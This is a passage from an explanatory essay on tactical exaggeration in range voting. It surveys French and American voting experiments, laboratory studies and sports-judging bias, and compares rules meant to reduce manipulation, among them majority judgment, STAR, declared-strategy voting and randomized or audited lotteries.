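A stronger reason for caution is that the coalition test lets one group exaggerate while everyone else stays sincere. The nine voters who defeated A in Darlington's larger election, for example, could not have done so if A's supporters had exaggerated too. Green-Armytage points out that whenever there is a Condorcet winner, range voting has at least one set of ballots that no group can profitably change. One such set has every voter give the Condorcet winner the top score and everyone else the bottom score. To elect another candidate, a group would have to outnumber the voters who prefer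 the Condorcet winner, which is impossible by definition. So an election that is manipulable when everyone is sincere may still have a stable result, provided that the majority knows it has to defend itself.

### Do the rankings depend on the model?

The percentage of elections that can be manipulated always depends on which elections are in the sample. *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda* (Teplova and Ianovski, 2022) tries to avoid this by calling one rule more manipulable than another only if it can be manipulated in every case where the other can, and in some others. The paper applies this test to rules under which voters approve a fixed number of candidates, and to versions of the Borda count that give points only to the highest-ranked candidates. With one exception, the test did not produce a meaningful ordering. Most rankings of voting rules must therefore rely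 on an assumption about which electorates are typical, although the comparison between range voting and its Condorcet hybrid does not.

Durand's 2026 paper models an electorate in which each voter has a probability θ of holding one particular ranking, say A, B, C, and otherwise holds a random one. Each ranked rule has a threshold for θ. In a large electorate, a group can almost certainly manipulate the election below that threshold and almost certainly can't above it. With three candidates, the threshold is 1/7, or about 14 percent, for plurality voting. It is zero for instant runoff voting, so even a slight shared tendency toward one ranking makes a large election almost certainly safe from manipulation. Without tuning, the model predicts fairly well how most ranked rules compare on the American and Netflix data.

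Durand leaves out range voting and other rules that use scores, but we can work out the three-candidate case. Suppose voters stretch their scores and give their second choice an average of s, measured as a fraction of the scale. Voters with random rankings split evenly between A and B. If those who prefer B exaggerate and those who prefer A do not, B gains a lead of (1 − θ)/6 per voter in the electorate. The voters who share the common ranking put A ahead by θ(1 − s). B can therefore win if

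θ < 1 / (7 − 6s).

C is harder to elect, so this is the threshold for range voting.

| Average score for the second choice, out of 10 | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 8 | 45% |
| 9 | 63% |

If sincere voters give their second choice a 0, range voting becomes plurality voting, and the threshold matches Durand's. As they score their second choice higher, A's lead over B shrinks, and more voters must share the ranking that puts A first to protect A. When the average second-choice score is 9, a group can still elect B even when more than 60 percent of voters share that ranking.

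## How people score candidates in surveys, experiments and elections

How easily a group can overturn an election depends on how much of the scale other voters leave unused. According to the theory, a strategic voter in a large election should use only the top and bottom scores, so the simplest test of whether people vote this way is to count the ballots that contain only those scores.

### French voters and the top of the scale

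Researchers in France have run experimental votes alongside real elections. *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2018) describes one held during the first round of the 2012 presidential election. Researchers invited 4,319 voters at five polling stations to fill in an experimental ballot, and 2,340 accepted. The ballots didn't count towards the election result, and participants weren't paid. They voted on the ten candidates twice, once by approval voting and once on a longer scale, which ran from 0 to 2 in Saint-Étienne, from −1 to 1 in Louvigny and from 0 to 20 in Strasbourg.

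After the researchers weighted the ballots to match the national vote, 42 percent of the scores on the 0-to-20 scale were 0, 3 percent were 20, and 55 percent were in between. With ten candidates on each ballot, there were fewer than three 20s for every ten ballots, so at least seven voters in ten gave nobody the top score. Many voters seem to have scored candidates the way French schools mark students, which is out of 20 and often with 10 as the pass mark. The most common score after 0 was 10, and about two thirds of all scores were multiples of 5.

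Few participants gave scores that contradicted their approvals. Fewer than 4 percent of those with a three-score ballot, and 9 percent of those scoring from 0 to 20, scored a candidate they had not approved above one they had. Most of the contradictions on the 0-to-20 scale were slight.

*Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2021) reports a similar experiment during the 2017 presidential election. At two polling stations in Hérouville, Normandy, 56 percent of voters took part. Each randomly received a ballot with scores from 0 to 3 or from 0 to 5.

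| | Scores from 0 to 3 | Scores from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ballots | 350 | 311 |
| Only top and bottom scores for all 11 candidates | 11.7% | 4.5% |
| Only top and bottom scores for the 5 major candidates | 18% | 8.7% |
| Both ends of the scale used | 83.5% | 65.0% |

The share of ballots that used only the top and bottom scores was less than half as large on the longer scale. Strategic voters have no use for extra middle scores, so their share should be the same on both scales. Many of the extreme ballots on the shorter scale therefore probably came from voters rounding off a milder opinion, and the lower figures are a better guide to how many people vote strategically. Those figures may still miss some strategic voters, because someone who puts the two front-runners at opposite ends of the scale gives up almost nothing by giving a middle score to a third candidate with no chance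 of winning.

Nearly all the 2017 voters gave several candidates the lowest score, so those who didn't use the whole scale were withholding the top score. On the scale from 0 to 3, 16 percent of voters gave nobody the top score, compared with 35 percent on the scale from 0 to 5. These voters appear to have graded candidates as if each score had a fixed meaning, since they didn't stretch their utilities to fill the scale. Most voters in Hérouville did use the whole scale, so an electorate like theirs would probably be harder to manipulate than the German electorate with its original ratings, but easier than the German electorate with stretched ratings.

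Voters also left more of the scale unused for some candidates than for others. On the scale from 0 to 5, only 7 percent of the voters who had not approved Marine Le Pen gave her a middle score, compared with 45 percent of those who had not approved Emmanuel Macron. Among voters who had approved Macron, 73 percent gave him a middle score. Jean-Luc Mélenchon and Benoît Hamon also received many middle scores, and these three had the highest totals, so voters had the most room to exaggerate about the candidates in contention. Mélenchon beat Hamon by about 1 percent of the scale per ballot, and a handful of voters could have overturned that lead by exaggerating. But the participants had little reason to exaggerate, because the winner would not take office.

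### Scales that ought to be equivalent

In 2012, a scale of 0, 1 and 2 produced different results from one of −1, 0 and 1, although in theory the two work exactly alike. The table shows some of the average scores, with 1 added to those from the second scale to make them comparable.

| Candidate | Scale of 0, 1, 2 | Scale of −1, 0, 1 (plus 1) |
|---|---|---|
| François Hollande | 0.94 | 1.14 |
| François Bayrou | 0.91 | 1.11 |
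| Nicolas Sarkozy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Marine Le Pen | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Eva Joly | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Jacques Cheminade | 0.12 | 0.51 |

Part of the difference came from how the researchers counted blanks. They treated a missing score as 0, the lowest score on the first scale but the middle one on the second, which helped little-known candidates on the second scale. In 2017 they counted blanks as the lowest score on every scale and gave out the different ballots at random within the same polling stations. Little-known candidates still did better on scales that included negative scores. On the three-score ballots, Cheminade's average rose from 0.14 to 0.37, while Le Pen's hardly changed. Voters without strong feelings about a candidate were apparently willing to write 0 but reluctant to write −1.

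Hollande won on every scale in 2012, but when negative scores were available, Le Pen fell from fifth place to eighth and Bayrou's lead over Sarkozy grew from 0.06 to 0.21. In a close race between a widely acceptable candidate and a divisive one, the choice of scale could therefore change the winner even if nobody votes strategically.

The length of the scale mattered less. In Hérouville, the major candidates' scores, as a share of the maximum, were about the same on a 0–5 scale as on a 0–3 scale. Only two candidates, both little known, gained significantly on the longer scale, by 2 or 3 percent of the scale. Fewer of a popular candidate's supporters gave the maximum on the longer scale, but fewer opponents gave 0, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Baujard and colleagues warn that these effects might not always cancel out. They also object that longer scales make voters' influence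 more unequal, because more voters leave part of the scale unused.

### American surveys

In the last days before the 2016 US presidential election, an online survey asked a representative panel of adults to vote under several rules. Igersheim, Durand and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Voting Methods*, analyse 2,347 responses. On a scale from 0 to 5, about half the respondents scored four candidates and the rest scored nine. Both groups also said how much they honestly wanted each candidate to win, regardless of the candidate's chances, so we can compare each set of range ballots with the same people's stated opinions. The table shows percentages of all scores.

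| Score | Range ballot, 4 candidates | Honest opinion, 4 candidates | Range ballot, 9 candidates | Honest opinion, 9 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.9 | 49.9 | 39.6 | 54.5 |
| 1 to 4 | 45.0 | 33.7 | 48.2 | 33.1 |
| 5 | 15.1 | 16.4 | 12.2 | 12.4 |

Respondents' ballots were less extreme than their opinions, mainly because they contained fewer 0s. Exaggeration would have made the ballots more extreme. Igersheim and colleagues conclude that people voted sincerely, with little or no strategy. The comparison also shows that it's risky to read an extreme score as an exaggeration. Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump both received many 0s and 5s on the range ballots, but their scores were just as concentrated at the extremes when people gave their honest opinions.

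The averages show some signs of exaggeration, but the wording of the questions may explain them. Bernie Sanders scored 0.37 points higher on the range ballots than in the honest opinions, and Ted Cruz 0.40 points higher, as if voters were overstating their support for candidates from their own camp. But the minor candidates Gary Johnson, Jill Stein and Evan McMullin each gained 0.43. In the question about honest opinions, 0 meant "Do not want this person elected", while on the range ballot it meant only "Worse". Someone who didn't want Stein to be president, but thought her better than Trump, could reasonably answer 0 to the first question and 2 to the second.

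A more specific comparison gives some evidence of exaggeration. People whose honest score for Clinton was below 5 gave her a range score that was, on average, 0.27 points higher. Among those who also gave Sanders an honest 5, the increase was 0.33. In similar comparisons the increase was as large as 0.65. Even so, Clinton won with four candidates and Sanders won with nine under both honest and range scores.

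Approval ballots from the same survey looked much more strategic. As a strategic voter would, 94 percent of respondents approved whichever of Clinton and Trump they preferred and not the other when there were four candidates, and 81 percent did when there were nine. Most of them probably weren't trying to vote strategically. Someone who likes one front-runner and dislikes the other will often cast that ballot anyway, because approval voting has no middle score.

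Advocates of range voting reported more extreme ballots in an exit poll at the 2004 US presidential election. According to their undated web page *Range voting "Encourages honesty"?*, 26 percent of participants voted "approval-style", and the true share was no more than 33 percent with 90 percent confidence. The page concludes that at least 74 percent voted honestly or partly so, although the upper limit of 33 percent would put the minimum at 67 percent. A ballot with George W. Bush at one end of the scale, John Kerry at the other and Ralph Nader in the middle would count as partly honest, even though it has the greatest possible effect on the contest between Bush and Kerry.

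The web page contrasts this result with plurality voting in 2000, when, according to polls, about 90 percent of those who thought Nader was the best candidate voted for someone else. The comparison is unfair to plurality voting because the voters in 2000 were choosing a president, while the exit poll's participants had already voted and were filling in a second ballot that would not count.

### Experiments with money at stake

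Laboratory experiments can provide the missing stakes. The researcher assigns each participant preferences among the candidates and pays them more when a candidate they prefer wins, so it is clear which result each participant should want. Baujard, Brunetti and colleagues (2025) ran elections of this kind in *How People Understand Voting Rules* and found that extreme scores were common under range voting, as the theory predicts.

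Extreme scores were just as common under majority judgment, which elects the candidate with the highest median grade, as under range voting, although the researchers had expected less strategic voting under majority judgment. Participants may have given extreme scores out of habit, without working out whether it helped. But habit can't be the whole explanation, because under majority judgment those who best understood the counting also voted the most strategically.

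Van der Straeten (2009) reports that rational choice theory also predicts individual votes very well in laboratory elections that use approval voting. It does badly for two-round elections, where the strategic calculation is harder. Under the single transferable vote, where the calculation is harder still, people vote sincerely. Range voting between two known front-runners is closer in difficulty to approval voting.

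Money may be one reason people exaggerate in the laboratory but not at a French polling station. Another may be that a laboratory candidate is only a sum of money, so participants have no opinion of the candidate to express. *Individual Behavior under Evaluative Voting* (2016) compares a laboratory experiment with the French experiment of 2012. It finds that the choice of scale made little difference in the laboratory, but that participants used the scales differently when the candidates were real, perhaps because a −1 for a politician feels like a condemnation.

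The Dutch study *Incentivized choice in large-scale voting experiments* tested whether stakes change how people vote on real parties. In a representative sample of 1,240 people, a donation to the winning party's campaign funds did not change how people voted. This is reassuring for researchers who rely on hypothetical ballots, though a donation is a much smaller prize than the presidency. The study also covered only approval and plurality voting, which have no middle scores, so it doesn't show whether stakes would make people avoid them.

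### Judges and their compatriots

Sports judges are professional scorers whose scores count, and some have an obvious favourite. In *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) studied 29,383 scores in freeski halfpipe, an Olympic event in which skiers perform jumps and tricks. Until the 2018/19 season, five judges from different countries scored each run from 0 to 100 and the result was the average, as in range voting with a very small electorate. Since then, panels have had six or seven judges, and the highest and lowest scores no longer count.

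| Compatriot's score compared with the rest of the panel | All scores counted | Highest and lowest dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Men's competitions | +0.43 | −0.10 |
| Women's competitions | +0.58 | +0.21 |

Under the old rule, judges also gave their compatriots the highest score on the panel significantly more often than the one time in five expected by chance. After the change, the favouritism was mostly too small to be statistically significant.

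The bias was small even before the change. An extra half point from one of five judges raises a skier's average by a tenth of a point, and the judges' scores for the same run typically differed by 2.4 points. An exaggerating judge could have added far more. But a judge's name appears beside every score, a head judge watches for outliers, and a reputation for bias might end a career. Voters with a secret ballot face none of these restraints, so we can infer little from the judges' moderation about how much voters would exaggerate.

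Some favouritism is sincere rather than exaggerated, since a judge may honestly prefer a style that is popular at home. Favouritism fell after the rule change, which suggests that at least some of it was deliberate, but the new panels were also larger, and an automatic alert for unusual scores came into use soon afterwards.

Judges in other sports favour compatriots too. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2022), in *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, found this bias in ski jumping over seven seasons. In figure skating, BuzzFeed News' *The Edge* compared each judge's scores with the average of the other judges' scores for more than 1,600 performances. Judges gave skaters from their own country an average of 3.4 points more, though not every judge was biased. Both sports have long discarded extreme scores, so discarding them doesn't guarantee impartial judging on its own.

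### Honest by choice, or for lack of practice?

Several public elections use ballots that resemble range voting. Latvian voters can cross out a candidate on their chosen party's list, mark the name with a plus or leave it alone, which amounts to a three-score scale. In Luxembourg and parts of Germany, voters can give several points to one candidate. These elections fill many seats, so voters are not choosing between two front-runners for a single office. Fargo adopted approval voting in 2018 and St. Louis in 2020, but approval ballots can't show whether voters would use middle scores. Paris has used four grades in its participatory budget since 2020, as *Grading and Ranking Large number of candidates* (2023) describes, but it ranks the projects by majority judgment.

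The evidence on middle scores in politics therefore comes mainly from people whose ballots didn't count. In *Une approche stratégique du vote*, François Allisson and Nicolas Brisset raised the broader objection that the French experiments treat a vote as a way of revealing preferences and neglect how voters use it to coordinate. In an ordinary campaign, polls show who is in contention, parties tell supporters what to do, and newspapers discuss the consequences. No campaign had prepared the French participants for a range election. The experimenters replied in *Vote par approbation, vote par note* (2014) with five points meant to qualify the claim that, without such a campaign, the experiments can't support conclusions about tactical voting. But Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon later accepted part of the objection. They wrote that if a country adopted range voting, parties and the media would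 probably discuss how to use it, and more people would vote strategically.

One reading of the evidence is that people score honestly because they want to. Sylvain Spinelli, who leads a French association that campaigns for range voting, describes voters who avoid the extremes as "abstaining just a bit" and leaving the decision to those who care more. The French results fit this description well, since voters withheld the top score from candidates they felt hadn't earned it, even though this reduced their influence. A single voter also loses very little by scoring honestly in a large election, so someone who enjoys giving a considered score of 7 could do so for years without noticing any loss.

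The other reading is that voters haven't yet had a reason to learn to exaggerate. Plurality voters have often heard that they shouldn't waste their vote, and most of Nader's admirers acted on that advice in 2000. Range voters have no such tradition, but a party could easily tell its supporters to give its candidate a 10 and the main rival a 0. Participants in paid experiments seem to learn to give extreme scores without such advice. Voters would learn fastest after a narrow defeat, when a party could show its supporters how few extra points would have changed the result, but a one-off experiment has no next election in which to apply the lesson.

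Hypothetical ballots may understate strategic voting. In the 2016 survey, respondents also voted under plurality voting, which they knew well, and gave minor parties more support than those parties received in the official count. Igersheim and colleagues note that this is normal for polls, and suggest that people may abandon minor parties on election day for fear of wasting their votes. If people use this familiar strategy less in surveys than in real elections, the same could be true of unfamiliar strategies, such as exaggerating scores in range voting. A better test would use repeated elections with real consequences, keeping voters' preferences the same and varying how close the race appeared.

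In a near tie, however, it may not matter much which reading describes most voters. Suppose only 4.5 percent of voters exaggerate, the share of extreme ballots on the 0–5 scale in Hérouville. In an electorate of 10,000, that is 450 people. If the front-runners are equally popular, a surplus of 36 exaggerators on one side, such as a split of 243 to 207, would overturn half of the other side's wins, even if the remaining 9,550 voters were honest.

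## Rules designed to remove the reward for exaggeration

Range voting rewards exaggeration because it adds up the scores, so every extra point counts. Reformers have proposed rules that collect similar ballots but count them differently, and they disagree about which part of the procedure causes the problem. This election, scored from 0 to 10, shows how several of these rules work.

| Voter | A | B | C |
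|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| **Total** | **32** | **29** | **25** |
| **Median** | **7** | **5** | **4** |

Under range voting, A wins by 3 points. Voters 4 and 5 prefer B to A, and either could make B win without the other's help by giving B 10 and A 0. B would win 32 to 28 if voter 4 did this, and 30 to 24 if voter 5 did.

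### Medians

Raising a score from 7 to 10 always increases a candidate's total, but it doesn't change the median if the 7 was already above it. Under majority judgment, which Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki introduced in 2007, voters grade each candidate in words such as "excellent" or "poor", and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) describes a tie-break in which the counters remove each tied candidate's median grade, compare the medians of the remaining grades, and repeat until they find a difference. For a candidate with grades of 2, 5, 6, 7 and 9, they would use 6 first, then 5, 7, 2 and 9.

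In the election above, A wins with a median of 7 to B's 5. Voter 4 already scores A below 7 and B above 5, so lowering A to 0 and raising B to 10 changes neither median. Voter 5 scores A at 8, above A's median. If voter 5 lowers that score to 4 or less, A's median falls to 4 and B wins.

Exaggeration can therefore still help voters who score both candidates high, because they can lower A's median, and voters who score both low, because they can raise B's. Many of these voters score the two candidates almost the same, so they also have the most room to exaggerate under range voting. In the 999-voter election from *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?*, 368 of B's 448 supporters can help B by exaggerating under majority judgment, 198 by lowering A's median and 170 by raising B's. Fourteen voters at the far right are enough to elect B, compared with nine under range voting. Fourteen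 are also enough on a six-point scale, because a voter only has to move a score to the other side of the median.

Majority judgment discards much of the information about strength of preference, since the median doesn't depend on how far the other grades lie from it. It can also elect one candidate when almost every voter prefers another. Suppose 49 voters grade A at 2 and B at 1, another 49 grade A at 6 and B at 5, and one voter grades A at 3 and B at 4. B wins with a median of 4 to A's 3, although 98 of the 99 voters prefer A.

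Balinski and Laraki dismiss such examples as contrived, but in Darlington's simulation of 100,000 pairs of candidates, on average 40 percent of voters graded both candidates above both medians or both below. These voters could have swapped their two grades without changing the result. A campaign could truthfully tell them that their preference may not count unless they use the ends of the scale, which gives them a new reason to exaggerate. In the paid laboratory elections described earlier, extreme scores were as common under majority judgment as under range voting.

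An honest vote can even make the voter's preferred candidate lose. Suppose four voters have graded A at 1, 2, 5 and 6, and B at 1, 3, 4 and 6. With an even number of voters, the median is the lower of the two middle grades, so B leads 3 to 2. A fifth voter then grades A at 5 and B at 6. The medians rise to 5 for A and 4 for B, and A wins.

### A runoff between the two highest totals

STAR voting, short for "score then automatic runoff", adds up the scores and sends the two candidates with the highest totals to a runoff. Each ballot then counts as one vote for the finalist it scores higher, whether by 1 point or by 10. In our election the finalists are A and B, and A wins by three votes to two. If voter 4 or voter 5 exaggerates by giving B 10 and everyone else 0, A still reaches the runoff and wins.

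Scores still decide the finalists, however, and B would beat C in a runoff by four votes to one. B's supporters would therefore like C to replace A in the runoff. Voter 5 can do this by giving B 10 and A 0 while leaving C at 3. A falls to 24 points, one fewer than C, and B wins the runoff. This ballot is misordered, because it scores C above A although voter 5 prefers A. Voter 4 can get the same result with an ordered ballot of 10 for B, 9 for C and 0 for A.

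Equal Vote, a group that campaigns for STAR, argues that voters can't act on such opportunities, which arise only when three or more candidates are nearly tied. It says that voters would need impossibly accurate information to use them, and that the other side could respond in kind. The group cites simulations by the statistician Jameson Quinn in which an individual's strategic vote under STAR was about as likely to backfire as to help. Under plurality voting, it was 17 times as likely to help as to backfire.

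In simulations of group manipulation using the American elections and Netflix contests described earlier, however, STAR and range voting were both manipulable more often than any Condorcet-consistent rule could be. In the Netflix contests, one manipulator under STAR could on average offset almost six sincere opponents when promoting the easiest challenger to elect, the highest figure for any rule in the simulations.

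The simplest group strategy, giving one candidate the top score and everyone else the bottom score, never worked under STAR in the American elections but worked in about 80 percent of the Netflix contests. Tied grades are the likely reason. Netflix users had only five grades to choose from, so many gave two films the same grade, and their sincere ballots did not count in a runoff between those films. The simulations still assigned each user a slight preference between the films, and manipulators voted according to theirs.

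Quinn's figures and the group simulations don't contradict each other, because Quinn's figures concern individual voters, while the simulations assume that manipulators know every ballot and that no one counters them. STAR protects sincere voters well against crude exaggeration if they score the finalists differently, but less well against an organized group that can promote a weak third candidate. The tradeoff is that STAR ignores strength of preference in the final decision, and with only two candidates it is majority rule.

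### Letting a program vote strategically

If some voters are better strategists than others, a computer program could strategize for everyone. In declared-strategy voting, which Lorrie Cranor and Ron Cytron described in 1996, voters report their preferences to a program. The program works out the best ballot for each voter in a simulated election, revises the ballots in response to the result, and repeats the process.

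Suppose the program applies the leader rule to our election, starting with A as the expected winner and B as the runner-up. It gives the top score to A on behalf of voters 1, 2 and 3, to B on behalf of 4 and 5, and to C on behalf of 2 and 4. A wins with 30 points to 20 for each of the others, and further rounds don't change the winner. The leader rule uses only the order of a voter's scores, so reporting a wider gap between A and B has no effect.

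But voter 5 can falsely report preferring C to A. The reported preferences now form a cycle, with majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A. The program never settles on a winner, so the result depends on when it stops. Gibbard's 1973 theorem implies that, with three or more candidates, no program can remove every opportunity to benefit from a false report unless it makes one voter a dictator or uses chance.

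The approach works better for rating a single item. *Approval-rating systems that never reward insincerity*, by LeGrand and Cytron, gives an example in which five critics rate the film *Videodrome* at 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.88, for an average of 0.716. Each critic wants the published rating to be as close as possible to their own, so the fifth can gain by reporting 1 instead of 0.88, which raises the average to 0.74. If all five keep adjusting their ratings, they can end up at 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, with an average of 0.7, where none of them can gain by changing again.

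LeGrand and Cytron prove that such a resting point always exists and that its average is always the same, even if several sets of ratings produce it. A program can therefore calculate 0.7 from the sincere ratings and publish it immediately. No critic can then bring the result closer to their own view by misreporting that view.

This rule is equivalent to taking a median, since 0.7 is also the median of the five ratings and the fixed numbers 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If the program can use ratings from −99 to 100 on the critics' behalf, the result is the ordinary median of the critics' ratings, 0.8.

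The guarantee doesn't extend to elections, because B's supporters want A's rating to be lower than B's, not close to their own opinion of A. The rule gives A 6, B 5 and C 4 when applied separately to each candidate in our election. Voter 5 can reduce A's rating to 4 and elect B by scoring A at 0. Even for a film, readers may find it hard to understand a published rating that isn't the average of the critics' ratings.

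### Leaving part of the result to chance

A voting rule, which may involve chance, is truthful if no voter can raise their expected utility by misreporting their preferences. In 1977 Gibbard proved that every truthful rule for ranked ballots is a lottery over two types of procedure. In one type, the result depends on only one voter's ballot, and in the other, the winner is always one of two candidates fixed in advance.

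Gibbard's 1978 theorem extended this approach to other kinds of ballot, as long as the number of possible ballots is finite. The theorem covers range ballots with whole-number scores, but not rules that ask for exact utilities. In *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (2013), Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen described characterizing all truthful rules for exact utilities as an open problem.

According to Wolitzky, Hylland showed in 1980 that if a truthful rule never elects a candidate when everyone prefers some other candidate, it must draw one voter at random and elect that voter's favorite. Voters may have unequal chances of being drawn.

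In our election, drawing a ballot at random elects A 40 percent of the time, B 40 percent, and C 20 percent. The winner's expected total is 29.4 points, compared with 32 under sincere range voting. Drawing two candidates at random and holding a majority vote between them raises the expected total to 31. This rule also gives voters no reason to misreport their preferences, but it can elect someone whom every voter likes less than the candidate left out of the draw.

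Procaccia (2010), in *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, asked how closely a lottery that gives voters no reason to lie can approximate a familiar voting rule. For rules that assign fixed points to each rank, he picks a voter at random and elects a candidate with probability proportional to the points on that voter's ballot. Each candidate's chance of winning then equals their share of all the points. His proof implies that, with m candidates, the winner's expected score is at least 2/(√m + 1) of the highest score, which is 73 percent with three candidates and 18 percent with 100.

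For plurality voting, no truthful rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For the Borda count, Procaccia's lottery guarantees slightly more than half of the highest score, which is barely better than picking a candidate at random. He proves that no truthful rule can do much better than half when there are many candidates. His lottery requires the points for each rank to be fixed, because voters who could choose the points themselves would each give them all to one favorite.

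Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen designed a rule to imitate range voting, with each voter's utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The rule elects a random candidate three quarters of the time. Otherwise, it picks a random voter and elects a random candidate from that voter's top √m (rounded down), where m is the number of candidates. The winner's expected total utility is at least 0.37/m^(3/4) of the highest total.

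Picking the winner at random guarantees 1/m, so the new guarantee is better only with 54 or more candidates. *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (2019) raises the guarantee to the order of 1/m^(2/3) and proves that no truthful rule can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

The results for three candidates are more encouraging, because truthful rules can make some use of strength of preference. In a large electorate, the best truthful rule based only on rankings guarantees between 61.6 and 64.1 percent of the highest total, while a truthful rule that also uses scores guarantees more than 66 percent. The rule that uses scores combines drawing a random voter's favorite with a lottery designed by Feige and Tennenholtz.

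The lottery works like a series of small exchanges made for one randomly drawn voter. Each exchange moves some chance of winning from the other two candidates to the middle candidate, and the share taken from the favorite grows with each exchange. A voter whose utility for the middle candidate is 0.6 would accept these exchanges until that share reached 60 percent. Reporting 0.6 stops the exchanges at that point, so a false report can only hurt the voter.

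However, no truthful rule can closely match range voting. With three or more candidates, none can guarantee a winner whose total score is at least 94 percent of the highest. The proof by Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen relies on exaggeration in a close race.

| Voter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **2.3** | **2** | **1** |

To reach 94 percent of A's total, a rule must elect A at least 54 percent of the time, which limits voter 1's expected utility to 0.838. If voter 1 claims that A is almost worthless, B appears to be the best candidate, with 2 points to A's 1.6, and the rule must strongly favor B to meet the same 94 percent guarantee. The lie therefore raises voter 1's expected utility to at least 0.88.

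### Making a near tie less decisive

Wolitzky also uses chance but doesn't require a dominant ballot. He calls a rule fully sincere if a voter gains by voting for a candidate only when they prefer that candidate to the lottery they would otherwise face, and never gains by voting for a less liked candidate instead of a more liked one. Among rules that depend only on vote totals, the fully sincere rule that responds most to voters' preferences gives each candidate a chance of winning equal to their share of the votes.

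Suppose A has 612 points, B has 608 and C has 80. Under this rule their chances of winning are about 47, 47 and 6 percent. A few extra points for B would barely change these chances, whereas under range voting they would change the winner. The drawback is that A, who has the most points, loses slightly more than half the time, and even C can win.

The rule doesn't restore the information in middle scores either. For a voter who knows the other ballots, the best ballot is still extreme, giving the top score to every candidate the voter prefers to the lottery. This ballot is sincere in Wolitzky's sense but doesn't show how much more the voter likes one approved candidate than another.

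The results are not always efficient either. In one of Wolitzky's examples, two voters use approval ballots under this rule. One voter's utilities for A, B, C and D are 9, 8, 6 and 0, and the other's are 6, 0, 9 and 8. In each of the two stable outcomes, one voter has an expected utility of 6.4 and the other 5.8. Tossing a coin between A and C would give each voter 7.5.

### Random checks in large electorates

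A large electorate may need much less randomness to keep voters honest. In *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations*, Núñez and Pivato keep the original voting rule but add a small chance of a check, which they compare to a tax audit. With probability q, the organizers draw one voter and two candidates at random, and the candidate that voter ranked higher wins. Otherwise, the original rule decides the election.

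If there is a check, lying about the order of candidates can only hurt a voter. The voter therefore does best to be honest when a check is likely enough compared with the chance that their ballot decides the ordinary election. In a large electorate where near ties are rare enough, the probability of a check, q, can be tiny, so the ordinary rule almost always decides the winner.

A choice between two candidates depends only on the order of their scores, so for range voting Núñez and Pivato use choices between lotteries over the candidates instead. For example, the choice could be between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. A voter with utilities of 10, 6 and 0 for A, B and C prefers B for certain, but a ballot of 10, 0 and 0 would result in the gamble. With a fine enough set of lotteries, nearly every voter does best to report scores very close to their true utilities.

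The method requires every voter to believe that near ties are extremely unlikely. The probability of a near tie must fall faster than 1/N as the number of voters N grows, because each voter has only a q/N chance of being checked.

The earlier voter can shift the margin by 8 points in an electorate of 10,000. If A is ahead by an average of 0.4 points per ballot, that voter has about a 4 × 10⁻²² chance of changing the winner by exaggerating. Even if q is one in a million, the probability that a check reaches the voter is 10⁻¹⁰, which is far higher.

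But if the front-runners are tied on average, the voter's chance of changing the winner is 0.75 percent. Even if the organizers always made a check, they would check this voter only 0.01 percent of the time. The method therefore fails in the close races where exaggeration matters most.

Núñez and Pivato acknowledge that their condition can fail when voters expect an even race and vote independently. In the conference version of their paper, they suggest an exception for voters who expect others to follow the herd, if the spread of possible margins grows faster than N. But with scores between 0 and 1, the margin can't exceed N, so its spread can't grow faster than N. A voter who sees the race as even could still consider a near tie very unlikely, but only if they expect a landslide and don't know who will win it.

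The method also assumes that voters respond to tiny probabilities. A one-in-ten-billion chance of a check won't deter a voter who ignores odds that small. In a large, lopsided election, the rule's main drawback is added complexity, because the organizers have to explain to voters why their scores might be used to choose between lotteries.

### When truthful rules must ignore strength of preference

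Truthful rules that involve no randomness can't use strength of preference, because once the other ballots are fixed, a voter is only choosing among definite winners. *Ordinality in Random Allocation* (2025) points out that whether a truthful rule can use strength of preference is less straightforward when the outcome is a lottery. For example, Feige and Tennenholtz's lottery is truthful and uses strength of preference.

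Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016), in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, prove that truthful rules satisfying a continuity condition can use only rankings. They analyze one person's report at a time, so the result applies to many decisions besides elections. How much the theorem rules out depends on the condition, which *Ordinality in Random Allocation* calls "uniform cone continuity" and describes as strong. The condition must be stricter than ordinary smoothness, because the odds in Feige and Tennenholtz's lottery change smoothly with the reported utility.

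Suppose a truthful rule must also give nearly the same odds for any two sets of utilities with the same order and nearly the same numbers. Apart from cases of indifference, the rule then can't take account of how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. For example, one voter may have utilities of 10, 6 and 0 and another 10, 1 and 0. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.01, 0.006 and 0 for the first and 0.01, 0.001 and 0 for the second. These numbers are almost identical, so the odds must be too. Dividing by 1,000 doesn't change either voter's preferences over lotteries, so a truthful rule must give the original utilities the same odds as the smaller ones. Dividing by ever larger numbers shows that the two voters must receive exactly the same odds, even though one likes the middle candidate much more than the other does.

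Stretching utilities to fill the scale violates this strict condition. A voter who hardly cares who wins might switch from a ballot of 10, 6, 0 to one of 10, 1, 0 after a tiny change of opinion. Anyone who accepts stretched ballots as sincere therefore has little reason to insist on the condition. Without it, truthful rules can make some use of strength of preference, but only by sometimes electing a candidate who doesn't have the highest total.
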